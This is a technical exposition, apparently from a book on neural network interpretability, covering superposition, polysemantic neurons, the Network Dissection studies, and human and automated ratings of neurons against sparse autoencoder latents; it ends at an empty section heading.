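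The angle between neighbours in a regular pentagon is 72 degrees. If property A alone is present with value 1, $h$ equals A's direction, and the network reads each property by taking a dot product with it:

| Property | Direction | Dot product | After ReLU | After a bias of −0.31 and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| B | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| C | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
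| D | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| E | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |

The readings for B to E should all be zero, so any nonzero reading there is interference. ReLU alone removes the two negative readings. The bias removes the two positive ones but lowers A's reading to 0.69. Lengthening the direction vectors to 1.20 and setting the bias to −0.45 brings A's reading back to 1 and keeps the others at 0. These settings recover A exactly only when it is at full strength; a value of 0.5, for example, comes back as 0.28. The trained pentagons that Elhage and colleagues report also combine a negative bias with adjusted lengths, but their bias is only slight.

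Interference is worse when two properties occur together. Suppose A and B are both present with value 1. With directions of length 1 and no bias, A's reading is 1.31 (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*), and so is B's. The other three readings are negative, so the network identifies the right properties, but both readings are too high. The problem is more serious when A and C occur together, because their directions add up to (0.19, 0.59), which is 0.62 times B's direction. The network therefore cannot distinguish A and C from a weaker B on its own.

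Sparsity makes such collisions rare. At 90 per cent sparsity, two or more of five independent properties are present in about 8 per cent of inputs, compared with 81 per cent at 50 per cent sparsity.

The nonlinearity matters too. In a version of the model without the final ReLU, two properties whose directions are not at right angles incur a cost proportional to $(W_i \cdot W_j)^2$, and keeping more properties than dimensions never pays. With the ReLU, and only property $i$ present at full strength, the cost of its interference with $j$ is proportional to

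$$\text{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j + b_j)^2,$$

which is zero whenever the dot product is negative or the bias outweighs it.

Each coordinate of the pentagon's hidden vector responds to several properties. The first is positive for A, B and E and negative for C and D, while the second responds to every property except A. This hidden layer has no nonlinearity, so we can rotate the pentagon, but no rotation makes each coordinate respond to only one property, because five directions cannot all lie on two axes.

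Elhage and colleagues then added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which turns its coordinates into neurons, and trained networks with ten properties and five neurons. For each rate at which properties were present, they trained 1,000 networks and kept the best. When each property was present at least half the time, every neuron responded to a single property. At lower rates, down to about 20 per cent, the three most important properties kept their own neurons and the next three shared two neurons: one property activated the first, another the second, and the third both. At 4 per cent or less, each property had its own pair of neurons, which used all ten possible pairs.

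Larger layers have far more room than the pentagon. Levine gives the standard result that in $n$ dimensions, the number of unit vectors that can have pairwise dot products below some small $\varepsilon$ in size grows exponentially with $\varepsilon^2 n$. Reading the values back is harder than finding room for the directions. If each property is present on a fixed share of inputs, adding properties means that more of them are present at once. Under some assumptions about $W$, Elhage and colleagues derive a limit on the number of properties that is only proportional to the number of dimensions, although it rises with sparsity.

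Superposition is the main theoretical reason for training SAEs with more latents than the layer has axes, but an SAE has to infer the directions from the activations alone. According to Levine, classical results guarantee that these directions are unique, up to order and scale, if few properties are present at a time and their combinations are varied enough. The guarantee doesn't apply to real activations, because their properties tend to occur together.

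### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is a hypothesis about why it happens. Polysemanticity can occur without superposition, but superposition in a layer of neurons implies polysemanticity. If each neuron responded to at most one property, every property would need its own neuron, so there could be no more properties than neurons.

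For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two properties. The first property produces the activations (1, 0.5) and the second produces (0.5, 1). Both neurons are polysemantic, but subtracting 0.67 times the second activation from 1.33 times the first recovers the first property exactly. Elhage and colleagues' definition of superposition excludes this case. They count a linear representation as being in superposition only if $W^T W$ has no inverse, which means that at least one direction is a weighted sum of the others. That is always true of five directions in a plane, but not of the two directions here. A network can end up with such neurons even though its basis is privileged, because the training loss measures errors in the output, not whether each neuron responds to a single property.

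Two properties that usually occur together can also merge. When a toy network has room for only one of two correlated properties $a$ and $b$, it represents $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and discards the difference. That unit then responds to both properties, and even a larger dictionary cannot separate them because the difference is lost.

A third possibility is a code that doesn't use directions at all. Elhage and colleagues describe a way to pack two numbers $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1 into a single activation $t$. With ten steps it is

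$$t = \frac{\lfloor 10x \rfloor + y}{10},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. If $x$ is 0.37 and $y$ is 0.62, then $t$ is 0.362. The first decimal place holds a rounded $x$, and the remaining places hold $y$. They doubt that networks do this often, because later layers would have to unpack the numbers before using them, and they estimate that packing and unpacking even a crude version would take about 36 neurons.

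Finally, a unit can look polysemantic because the reader doesn't know what it tracks, and Smith's loop counter can look uninterpretable for the same reason. A unit for wind chill would respond to still, freezing days and to milder days with a gale, and a reader might mistake these for two unrelated concepts.

These cases make polysemantic neurons weaker evidence for superposition than they first appear. Elhage and colleagues point to more specific evidence from the vision network InceptionV1, where the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth. Their toy model predicts this rise if the properties that later layers detect, such as floppy ears, are rarer than the edges that early layers detect. This evidence is still indirect, because nobody has a list of the properties that InceptionV1 represents.

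### Whether one property is one direction

The pentagon and the SAE both rely on the assumption that each property has one direction and that a longer vector in that direction means more of the property. Networks could break this assumption by putting several properties on one direction. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, point out that positive values could stand for one property and negative values for another, as long as the two never occur together. The next layer would separate them with weights of 1 and −1, each followed by a ReLU.

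Their second example uses three ranges of a single value $x$. Among three expressions, $x$ is the largest when $x$ is below 1, $2x-1$ when $x$ is between 1 and 2, and $5x-7$ when $x$ is above 2. A later layer that compares them can respond differently to low, medium and high values. The example shows that a network could do this but doesn't show how often networks do. The two-sign case at least resembles the gated neuron that is strongly positive on comparison operators and strongly negative on phrases about time. An SAE can handle that case with two latents whose decoder vectors point in opposite directions, but it has no equally simple way to handle a property present only at medium values.

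Tamkin and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the network. At chosen layers, they replace each activation vector with a sum of the few vectors, called codes, that are most similar to it in a learned list. Each code is either fully on or off, so its strength cannot carry a second meaning. But graded properties such as sentiment then need several codes. The network also needs further training to work with the codes, so they describe a modified network.

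In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues propose regions instead of directions as the units of meaning. In a ReLU network, each pattern of active and inactive neurons corresponds to a flat-sided region of the input space, called a polytope. Within one polytope, the whole network reduces to a single matrix multiplication plus a constant. On this account, activations in the same region have a similar meaning, and stretching a vector can change its meaning by moving it across a boundary. Black and colleagues found that rescaling the activations of a layer in InceptionV1 changed what the later layers represented.

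This is a problem for the simplest version of the direction account, in which rescaling should change only the strength, but it doesn't rule out directions combined with thresholds. In the pentagon with length 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, a value of 0.3 for A gives a reading of 0 and a value of 1 gives a reading of 1, although both vectors point the same way. Rescaling can also produce activations that never occur in normal use.

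Some properties may need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, ICLR 2025). If the seven days are evenly spaced, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. Tuesday and Sunday then both have a dot product of 0.62 with Monday's direction, so that direction alone can't distinguish them. Two dimensions can distinguish all seven days, and they also make it easy to calculate with days, because "two days later" becomes a turn of 103 degrees. Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if it does not split into parts that vary independently or that never occur together.

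The circle alone could be seven separate directions in superposition. The seven days form a heptagon, much like the pentagon, and properties that never occur together are good candidates for sharing a plane. An SAE could give each day its own latent and reconstruct every point. The calendar order is harder to explain this way, since seven unrelated properties could appear in any order. Engels and colleagues also changed the position on the circle inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and the answers changed accordingly. For those calculations, the plane is a better unit than any one direction in it, and no pair of axes in the plane is more natural than another.

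### How neurons could compute with a spread-out direction

The privileged basis makes superposition puzzling, because it is unclear how a layer could do useful nonlinear computation on a direction spread across many neurons. A network needs its nonlinearities to compute anything that a single matrix multiplication can't, and they act on one neuron at a time. A moderate change along a direction that runs across 100 neurons barely affects any single neuron, and over such a small range a smooth function like GELU is almost a straight line.

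The post *Some additional SAE thoughts* gives an example with 100 GELU neurons. A direction of length 1 spread equally over them has a coordinate of 0.1 in each. Moving the input by 1 or −1 along a single neuron's axis gives outputs of 0.84 and −0.16, which is clearly nonlinear. Moving it by the same amounts along the spread-out direction, and measuring the output along that direction too, gives 0.54 and −0.46, which is close to linear.

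Making the input ten times larger solves this. Each neuron then receives 1 or −1, and the combined outputs are 8.4 and −1.6, ten times the single neuron's response. In general, the input has to grow by the square root of the number of neurons. The author had found distributed directions implausible partly because of an implicit assumption that the factor would be the number of neurons, here 100. With ReLU and nothing else active, the input doesn't need to be larger, because ReLU bends at exactly zero however small the input is.

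The post points out that if half the coordinates of a direction are positive and half are negative, the bends cancel and the output along that direction is exactly linear. Most directions in a high-dimensional space are close to balanced, so the post concludes that most are of little use for nonlinear computation. That conclusion depends on reading the output along the same direction as the input. The next layer's weights can instead add up all 100 activations, which with ReLU neurons gives a multiple of the input's absolute value, a nonlinear function.

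Enlarged inputs also interfere with one another more. The post's simulation with 100 neurons varied how many neurons each direction used and how many other directions were active. Using more neurons per direction made room for a larger number of nearly orthogonal directions, but fewer could be active at once before the response became roughly linear. As in the pentagon, this works only if the properties are sparse.

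Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find such solutions. They trained networks with 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 properties, which could now be negative. The exact method, $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, takes two neurons per property, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 properties. Each neuron was used for one property when all the properties were always present, but for many when each property was present in only one of every 1,000 inputs. In that second case, the network still produced useful approximations of the absolute values.

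At intermediate sparsity, some neurons were clean and others were polysemantic, and the most important properties tended to be represented by the clean ones. Many neurons had one large weight and several small ones. The strongest activations of such a neuron would suggest a single property, while its weaker activations would reflect a mixture of properties.

Part of the method is visible in one of the smaller networks, where a neuron takes in property 1 with weight 2 and property 2 with weight −½, and passes its activation on to the two outputs with weights ½ and 2. If property 1 is 1, the activation is 2, which contributes the correct value of 1 to the first output but an unwanted 4 to the second. If property 2 is −1, the activation is ½, which contributes the correct 1 to the second output and only an unwanted ¼ to the first. The interference is therefore mostly from property 1 to the second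 output. A second neuron pushes that output below zero whenever property 1 would disturb it, and the final ReLU sets the negative result to zero. The computation in this network depends on a few particular neurons, so a description that left out their axes would not explain how the correction works.

A network can also spread a computation across layers. *Some additional SAE thoughts* reports a small test in which a network of MLP layers learned an arbitrary output for each pair of inputs. The error fell gradually across the layers, and most answers became correct only near the end, rather than each layer completing the answers for some of the pairs. If language models work similarly, some directions in the middle layers represent half-finished results, and a neuron or latent there need not correspond to a concept that a person could name. The author doesn't consider the test decisive.

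## Human viewers and labelled images: neurons in convolutional networks

Researchers first used image networks to test whether the axes of a trained layer carry meaning. In these networks, a person can look at the pictures that activate a unit and judge what they have in common. The early tests used AlexNet, a 2012 network now mainly of historical interest, and led to opposite conclusions.

### Random directions that look like neurons

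Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single neurons with random directions in the same layer. For each neuron, they looked for the images that activated it most, using images the network had not seen in training. For a random direction $v$, they looked for the images whose activations in that layer had the highest dot product with $v$. They did this for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then for AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

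The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a neuron. In the digit network, the top images for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the neuron basis is no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer.

Szegedy and colleagues' evidence was a few rows of images that they judged by eye, without independent raters or a score. Digits also make it easy to find a shared property, since any row made up mostly of 2s shares several strokes. Some descriptions join two properties with "or", such as "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke" for a single neuron. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that the top-activating images do not explain how a layer behaves on other inputs.

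### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced judgement by eye with a score. They assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects, object parts and scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

The method takes one channel at a time and sets a threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in all images. It then enlarges the channel's map to the size of the image and marks the region above the threshold. If $M(x)$ is the marked region in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, the score is the intersection over union,

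$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions, and the denominator is the number in at least one. If a channel's highest score for any concept is above 0.04, Bau and colleagues call the channel a detector for that concept. They then count how many different concepts have at least one detector in the layer.

A score of 0.04 is a low bar. Suppose the marked regions cover 1,000 pixels, the concept covers 1,500, and 100 pixels are in both. The union is 2,400 pixels and the score is 0.042, so the channel passes with a precision of 10 per cent and a recall of 7 per cent. The bar is set so low partly because the threshold for marking regions is fixed. If the marked regions cover 0.5 per cent of the pixels and the concept covers 5 per cent, even a channel that never marks a wrong pixel scores only 0.1. Bau and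 colleagues report that changing the bar changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

*Network Dissection* tested the claim about random directions on an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, multiplying the 256-dimensional activation vectors of its last convolutional layer by a random rotation matrix $Q$. If most directions were equally meaningful, the rotated axes would match about as many concepts as before, though different ones. Instead, the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotation need not change the network's accuracy, because the next layer can undo it by multiplying by $Q^T$.

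Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on two more AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the count dropped in both. To check whether later layers could also learn from rotated activations, they froze the convolutional layers of a network with 50.3 per cent accuracy and retrained the rest from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9 per cent with the original axes and 51.7 per cent with rotated ones, so the later layers could learn about equally well from either.

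Zhou and colleagues also offer a way to reconcile these results with the earlier ones. Some of their rotated directions, such as one for heads, had top images consistent enough to pass by the standard of 2013, but scored lower than single channels across the whole collection. A likely explanation is that a random direction in 256 dimensions gives each channel a weight of only about 0.06 in size, so it reaches its highest values when a few channels with positive weights are extremely active. The top images then show what those channels detect, while the weaker activations are a mixture of everything else.

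The rotation test is good evidence that neurons match named concepts better than random directions do, but it doesn't compare neurons with the best directions in the layer. The result also depends on the list of concepts, because a channel counts as uninterpretable if it tracks something Broden doesn't label.

Training choices affect how well the axes line up with concepts. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors while accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its axes more freely as it learns.

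Widening the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels produced detectors for many more concepts, which fits the idea that a larger network has dedicated neurons for properties that a smaller one has to combine. But widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 channels, brought no significant increase. The network may have reached the limit of what it could separate, or more concepts may not have helped it recognise scenes.

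### Supposed object detectors as classifiers

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs…?* (2020), Gale, Martin and colleagues found units in AlexNet that look like clean object detectors but are poor classifiers. They recorded the activations of about 5,200 hidden units on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if more than 75 per cent of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same kind of object.

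By that rule, one unit in the first fully connected layer is a detector for Monarch butterflies, because 59 of the 60 images that activate it most show them. However, the data contain 1,241 Monarch images, so a threshold that admits only the top 60 images gives a recall of 5 per cent. 72 of the Monarch images do not activate the unit at all.

A lower threshold catches more butterflies. Gale and colleagues choose the one that maximises informedness, which is recall plus specificity minus 1, where specificity is the share of other images that stay below the threshold. The butterfly unit scores 0.82 out of 1. Yet Gale and colleagues report that more than 99 per cent of the images above this threshold are not Monarchs. (Their other figures imply slightly less than 99.)

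Much of this is because the class is rare: only about one image in 580 shows a Monarch. Suppose a unit exceeds its threshold on 90 per cent of the Monarchs and 8 per cent of all other images, which also gives an informedness of 0.82. It then fires on about 1,100 Monarchs and 57,600 other images, so 98 per cent of the images it fires on don't show a Monarch. An image above the threshold is still 11 times as likely as an average image to show one, so the unit carries information about Monarchs, even though it can't be used alone to find them.

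Gale and colleagues suggest that a reasonable detector should, at some threshold, have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. They conclude that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors. The highest recall of any unit before its first false alarm was 8 per cent, for another butterfly unit.

This conclusion covers only ImageNet's classes, and a different label might fit some of the units better. Gale and colleagues allow for this, writing that the butterfly unit responds to unknown properties more frequent in Monarchs than in other classes.

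Even the class a unit is matched with can depend on the measure. One alternative measure takes the difference between a unit's mean activation on a class and its mean activation on everything else, then divides it by the sum of the two means. One hidden unit scores 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images is the orangutan, at 14 per cent.

Gale and colleagues also examined the channels that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in three newer networks. No channel had more than 58 bus images in its top 100, and several had none. Buses made up only 0.3 per cent of the test images, so 58 is still far above chance. The two methods also differ in what they measure, since Network Dissection scores regions within Broden's images, while Gale and colleagues count whole ImageNet photographs. The low counts are therefore compatible with the original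 scores, but they show that a score just above 0.04 guarantees little about a channel's top images.

A unit that classifies a concept poorly can still affect the network's output. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes an experiment in which removing a single "snow" unit from a scene classifier lowered its accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 per cent. In a network that generates pictures of churches, where no single unit was responsible for trees, removing twenty "tree" units erased more than half of the tree pixels.

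### How many neurons people can name

Estimates of the share of interpretable neurons vary widely. Bau and colleagues count 194 of the 256 channels (76 per cent) in AlexNet's last convolutional layer as interpretable, because human raters agreed with a written description of the image patches that activated each channel most strongly. Gale and colleagues showed people 100 synthetic images per unit, generated to activate that unit strongly, and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of viewers said yes for only 4 per cent of the units in the same layer.

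The second question was narrower because it excluded colours and textures, but this explains only part of the gap. Of the 194 channels in the first count, 135 had object or scene labels, which is 53 per cent of the layer. The two groups also saw different kinds of images, one natural and the other synthetic, and one network had learned scenes while the other had learned objects. A percentage of interpretable neurons therefore means little without details of the question, the images and the network's training.

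Synthetic images can also reveal mixtures. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) generated images for AlexNet's fully connected units from several starting points. The images for some units showed the same hybrid every time, such as a yellow dog combined with a bathtub, while those for other units consistently showed a single thing, such as an arch.

Olah and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1 in more detail. In their experience, most neurons that seem mysterious at first have a simple explanation. But they also found many polysemantic neurons, including one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A researcher can still list these cases and study each one. Tracing a computation through the neuron is difficult, however, because later layers receive the same number from it for a cat as for a car, so the information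 that separates the two has to come from other neurons.

### An automatic score for learned directions

If neurons are more interpretable than random directions but often mix concepts, an algorithm might find directions that are more interpretable than neurons. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) tested this without human viewers. Its interpretability index for a direction is the average similarity between all pairs of the five images that activate it most. Similarity is measured mainly with LPIPS, which compares how two images activate another trained vision network.

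To validate this measure, Klindt and colleagues used data from an experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which people saw images that strongly activated a neuron and chose which of two other images also strongly activated it. Klindt's group had a program choose the image most similar to the examples. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the program's agreement with people reached 0.71 in the early layers of ResNet50, a widely used image network. Agreement was worse in later layers, so they restricted their main comparison to an early layer with 256 neurons, in a ResNet50 trained on small images from ten classes.

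They obtained their best directions with K-means, which sorts the activation vectors into *K* groups and uses the centre of each group as a direction. These directions had a higher average index than the neurons. An SAE's directions also scored higher than the neurons, but not higher than the K-means directions. The SAE was small and early, so the ranking of the two methods may not hold for current SAEs.

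Scoring K-means this way is a problem because a neuron's top images need similar values on only one coordinate of the activation vector, whereas images near the centre of a group have similar values on all 256. A measure that compares activations in another vision network will probably give such images a high similarity score, whether or not the group corresponds to anything the original network uses.

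Klindt and colleagues found that K-means directions scored higher than neurons on the index even in an untrained network. Colour was the best predictor of which images activated a direction in that network, and training made class labels much more informative. The gap between neurons and K-means directions therefore comes partly from the images and the clustering, so a higher index alone is weak evidence that training stored concepts along those directions.

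They also tried the simplest combination, adding the activations of two neurons. Most pairs had a lower index than the better of their two neurons, but a fair number had a higher one. Neurons that already had a high index gained the least. One would expect this if some properties have their own neuron and others are spread over several.

### Learned dictionaries and human viewers

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues compared neurons with directions from a learned dictionary in three online experiments with 481 participants in total (*Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, 2024, revised 2026). In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine contrasting images, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. Each participant saw images for either neurons or dictionary directions,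 not both.

The dictionary came from non-negative matrix factorisation, not from an SAE. This method takes a table $A$ of activations, with one row per image and one column per neuron, and approximates it as

$$A \approx Z D^T,$$

where neither $Z$ nor $D$ has negative entries. Each column of $D$ is a direction, and $Z$ records how strongly each image uses it. Colin and colleagues preferred it because activations after a ReLU are never negative, while an SAE can learn decoder vectors that point outside the range of possible activations. They also consider it more stable.

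The first experiment had a flaw that also affects earlier work with this task. If a unit detects fish scales, the images that activate it most show fish and those that activate it least may show dogs, so a participant can pick the fish without noticing the scales. For the second and third experiments, Colin and colleagues chose contrasting images from the same or related categories. They checked the trials themselves and judged that the change had only partly solved the problem. The table shows the average share of correct choices.

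| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| I: ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II: ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III: VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The dictionary directions did better each time, and the differences were statistically significant. In the two experiments with matched categories, accuracy for dictionary directions rose with layer depth (correlations of 0.35 and 0.38), while accuracy for neurons showed no significant trend.

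The way Colin and colleagues chose the directions limits what we can conclude from their results. For each of 80 neurons in each network, they took the neuron's 300 top images, learned a dictionary of ten directions from the layer's activations on those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, this procedure may return a direction for cats alone, which is easier to recognise but leaves out the cars. The experiments show that people understand a neuron's largest group of images better than its full mixture. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test dictionaries learned from a whole layer's activations, which is how researchers normally train SAEs.

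### A ranking that depends on the basis

In the same data, the ranking of the two networks depends on whether dictionary directions or neurons are compared. With dictionary directions, ResNet50 is significantly more interpretable than VGG16, at 85.1 per cent compared with 81.5. With neurons, VGG16 is slightly ahead, at 77.1 per cent compared with 76.2, but the difference is not significant. VGG16 was also ahead in an earlier automated comparison based on neurons.

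Colin and colleagues attribute the change to superposition. They measure how closely a dictionary direction $d$ in a layer of $p$ neurons follows a single axis with

$$\frac{\sqrt{p} - \|d\|_1 / \|d\|_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1},$$

where $\|d\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute coordinates and $\|d\|_2$ is the vector's length. The value is 1 if the direction uses one neuron and 0 if it uses all of them equally. With four neurons, the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) has a value of 0.59. The average is 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, so ResNet50's directions are spread over more neurons, and looking at its neurons one by one should understate how interpretable it is.

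That explanation of the ranking is reasonable, but the measure doesn't establish superposition, because directions can be spread over several neurons without it. A dictionary of ten directions also can't show whether a layer has more directions than dimensions. Whether or not superposition is the cause, a low score for neurons in a comparison of models may mean that the network is hard to understand, or only that its concepts don't line up with individual neurons.

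### Below the strongest activations

Most of these studies rely on the images that activate a unit most. These images are useful for suggesting a label, and if they show several unrelated things, the unit is probably polysemantic. But they cannot establish that a unit responds to only one thing, because other things may cause its weaker activations.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found a neuron in ResNet50 that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Another neuron responds to birds throughout most of its range, but to different kinds of bird at different activation levels.

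They also measured how much of each neuron's effect on the network came from its top images, by setting each neuron to zero in turn and recording how far the accuracy and the loss changed on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. On average, the 100 images with the highest activation accounted for 1.5 per cent of a neuron's total effect. The top tenth of images accounted for 31 per cent and the top half for 77 per cent.

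Each of the top 100 images still has about eight times the effect of an average image, so they are a sensible place to start. The total may also exaggerate the importance of the other images, because it adds up the sizes of all changes, helpful or harmful, so tiny accidental changes on thousands of images can outweigh a few large ones. But one automatic method that Oikarinen and Weng discuss bases its label on 15 top images, which account for about 0.3 per cent of the neuron's measured effect.

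Learned directions could have the same weakness. Colin and colleagues tested people only with strongly activating images, so their results don't show whether a dictionary direction keeps its meaning at lower activations. Klindt and colleagues varied the activation level in their automatic version of the task. Accuracy fell for both neurons and K-means directions as activations moved from the extremes towards the middle of the range, but it remained higher for the K-means directions.

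## Rating what units respond to in text: MLP neurons against latents

A person can take in nine images at a glance, but to rate a unit in a language model, they must read dozens of excerpts and work out what the tokens that activate it have in common. Researchers have collected ratings from both people and language models. These ratings are a large part of why latents replaced neurons as the standard unit of study after 2023. Later comparisons have found a much smaller gap between the ratings of latents and neurons, and almost none under some conditions.

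### Human ratings and automated scores

In a blind rating, a person reads excerpts with the unit's activation marked on each token and judges whether they share a property, without knowing whether the unit is a neuron or a latent. The rater is often an author of the study, so the blinding matters. The method is slow, and none of the studies described here rated more than 200 units this way.

Automated scoring gives the reading to a language model and adds a test:

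1. The model reads excerpts marked with the unit's activations and writes a short description, such as "names of rivers".
2. In a new session, the model receives only the description and some unmarked excerpts, and predicts where the unit fires.
3. The researcher compares the predictions with the true activations.

The score is often the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a unit's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4, and the model predicts 0, 0, 9, 0 and 0. The model has identified the strongest activation but missed the weaker one, and the correlation is 0.88. In simpler versions, the model only predicts whether the unit fires, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

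Both kinds of score depend on the model as well as the unit. A low score can mean that the unit has no simple pattern, that the model described the pattern badly, or that the model failed to apply a good description.

### Early ratings of neurons

In 2021, Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed that an MLP works like a memory (*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*). In their account, a neuron's input weights are a key that matches certain texts, and its output weights are the value the neuron adds to the residual stream when the key matches. To check whether the keys match anything recognisable, they took ten neurons from each of 16 layers and found the 25 text prefixes that activated each neuron most. Human experts then noted any pattern shared by at least three of the 25.

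The experts found at least one pattern for every neuron, but a pattern only had to appear in three of 25 prefixes to count. They found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average, which is what one would expect if most of the neurons were polysemantic. Patterns in the early layers were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word, while patterns in later layers more often concerned meaning.

Two years later, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced automated scoring on a large scale in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 wrote a description of each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, then used the description to predict the neuron's activations. The score was the correlation between predicted and true activations. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3 per cent, had a description that scored 0.8 or more. Some of the low scores may be due to GPT-4's limits in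 writing descriptions and predicting activations, but the result gave little support for using neurons as units.

### The ratings that favoured latents

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) compared neurons and latents in a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. They trained an SAE on the MLP activations, so the neurons and the 4,096 latents were two descriptions of the same vectors. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

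For the human rating, they divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals between zero and the maximum, and drew excerpts from all of them, since strong examples alone can hide polysemanticity. A blinded rater, who was one of the authors, formed an interpretation of each unit and scored it for:

- confidence in the interpretation (up to 3 points);
- how well the most active tokens fit it (up to 5);
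- how well the next tokens that the unit makes more likely fit it (up to 3, with a possible extra point if only the strongest effects fit);
- how specific it is (up to 3).

The maximum is 14, because a unit with full marks for its next tokens cannot receive the extra point. The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and latents. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent interval scored 12.

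A gap this large is unlikely to be a sampling accident, but it rests on one person's judgement. The comparison left out 460 latents, 11 per cent of the dictionary, because they never fired on the sample text or fired extremely rarely. In a comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda reports that he trained an SAE on another one-layer model and also found many interpretable latents. However, more than half of his latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and he could not interpret the direction that nearly all of these shared.

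For the automated scores, Bricken and colleagues had the language model Claude 2 describe each unit from 49 excerpts and predict its activations on 60 others. Half of the 60 came from across the unit's activation range, ten were random, and twenty contained the unit's most activating tokens in other contexts. The last group makes it harder for a description that only names a token to score well when the unit responds to that token only in particular contexts. The predictions were significantly better for latents than for neurons.

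A second automated test looked at the units' effects on the model's output. Claude 2 received the same description and a list of tokens, half of which the unit makes more likely and half random, and judged which could plausibly come next. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is good evidence for the latents because SAE training uses only the activations, not how those activations affect the output.

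The size of the latents' lead in the first test depends on the choice of excerpts. Bricken and colleagues also calculated scores that weighted each excerpt by how common its kind is in ordinary text. Many latents then scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. Latents fire so rarely that, as with AlexNet's Monarch unit, even a few false alarms per thousand tokens can outnumber the correct predictions. The original test shows whether a description fits a latent in text chosen to activate it, while the weighted test is closer to measuring whether the description could find the latent's activations in a large body of text, which the descriptions of many latents could not do.

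Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extended the comparison to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. They manually inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random latents from an SAE with about a million latents. The neurons seemed much less interpretable than the latents and typically fired in several unrelated contexts. They formed this impression by reading the examples, and they reported no scores and did not mention blinding.

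They then scored 100 neurons and 100 latents automatically, with Claude 3 Opus as the reader, and the latents again did significantly better. Latents also scored higher than neurons when Claude 3 Opus rated how well each unit's description matched the text on which the unit fired, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match).

Some of the gap could come from the units' location in the model rather than their kind. The latents came from the residual stream halfway through the model, which collects the output of all the earlier layers, while each neuron belongs to a single MLP. The 0-to-3 rating also limits the comparison because it reflects precision but not recall, which Templeton and colleagues say was harder to measure.

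### Neurons under the same test as latents

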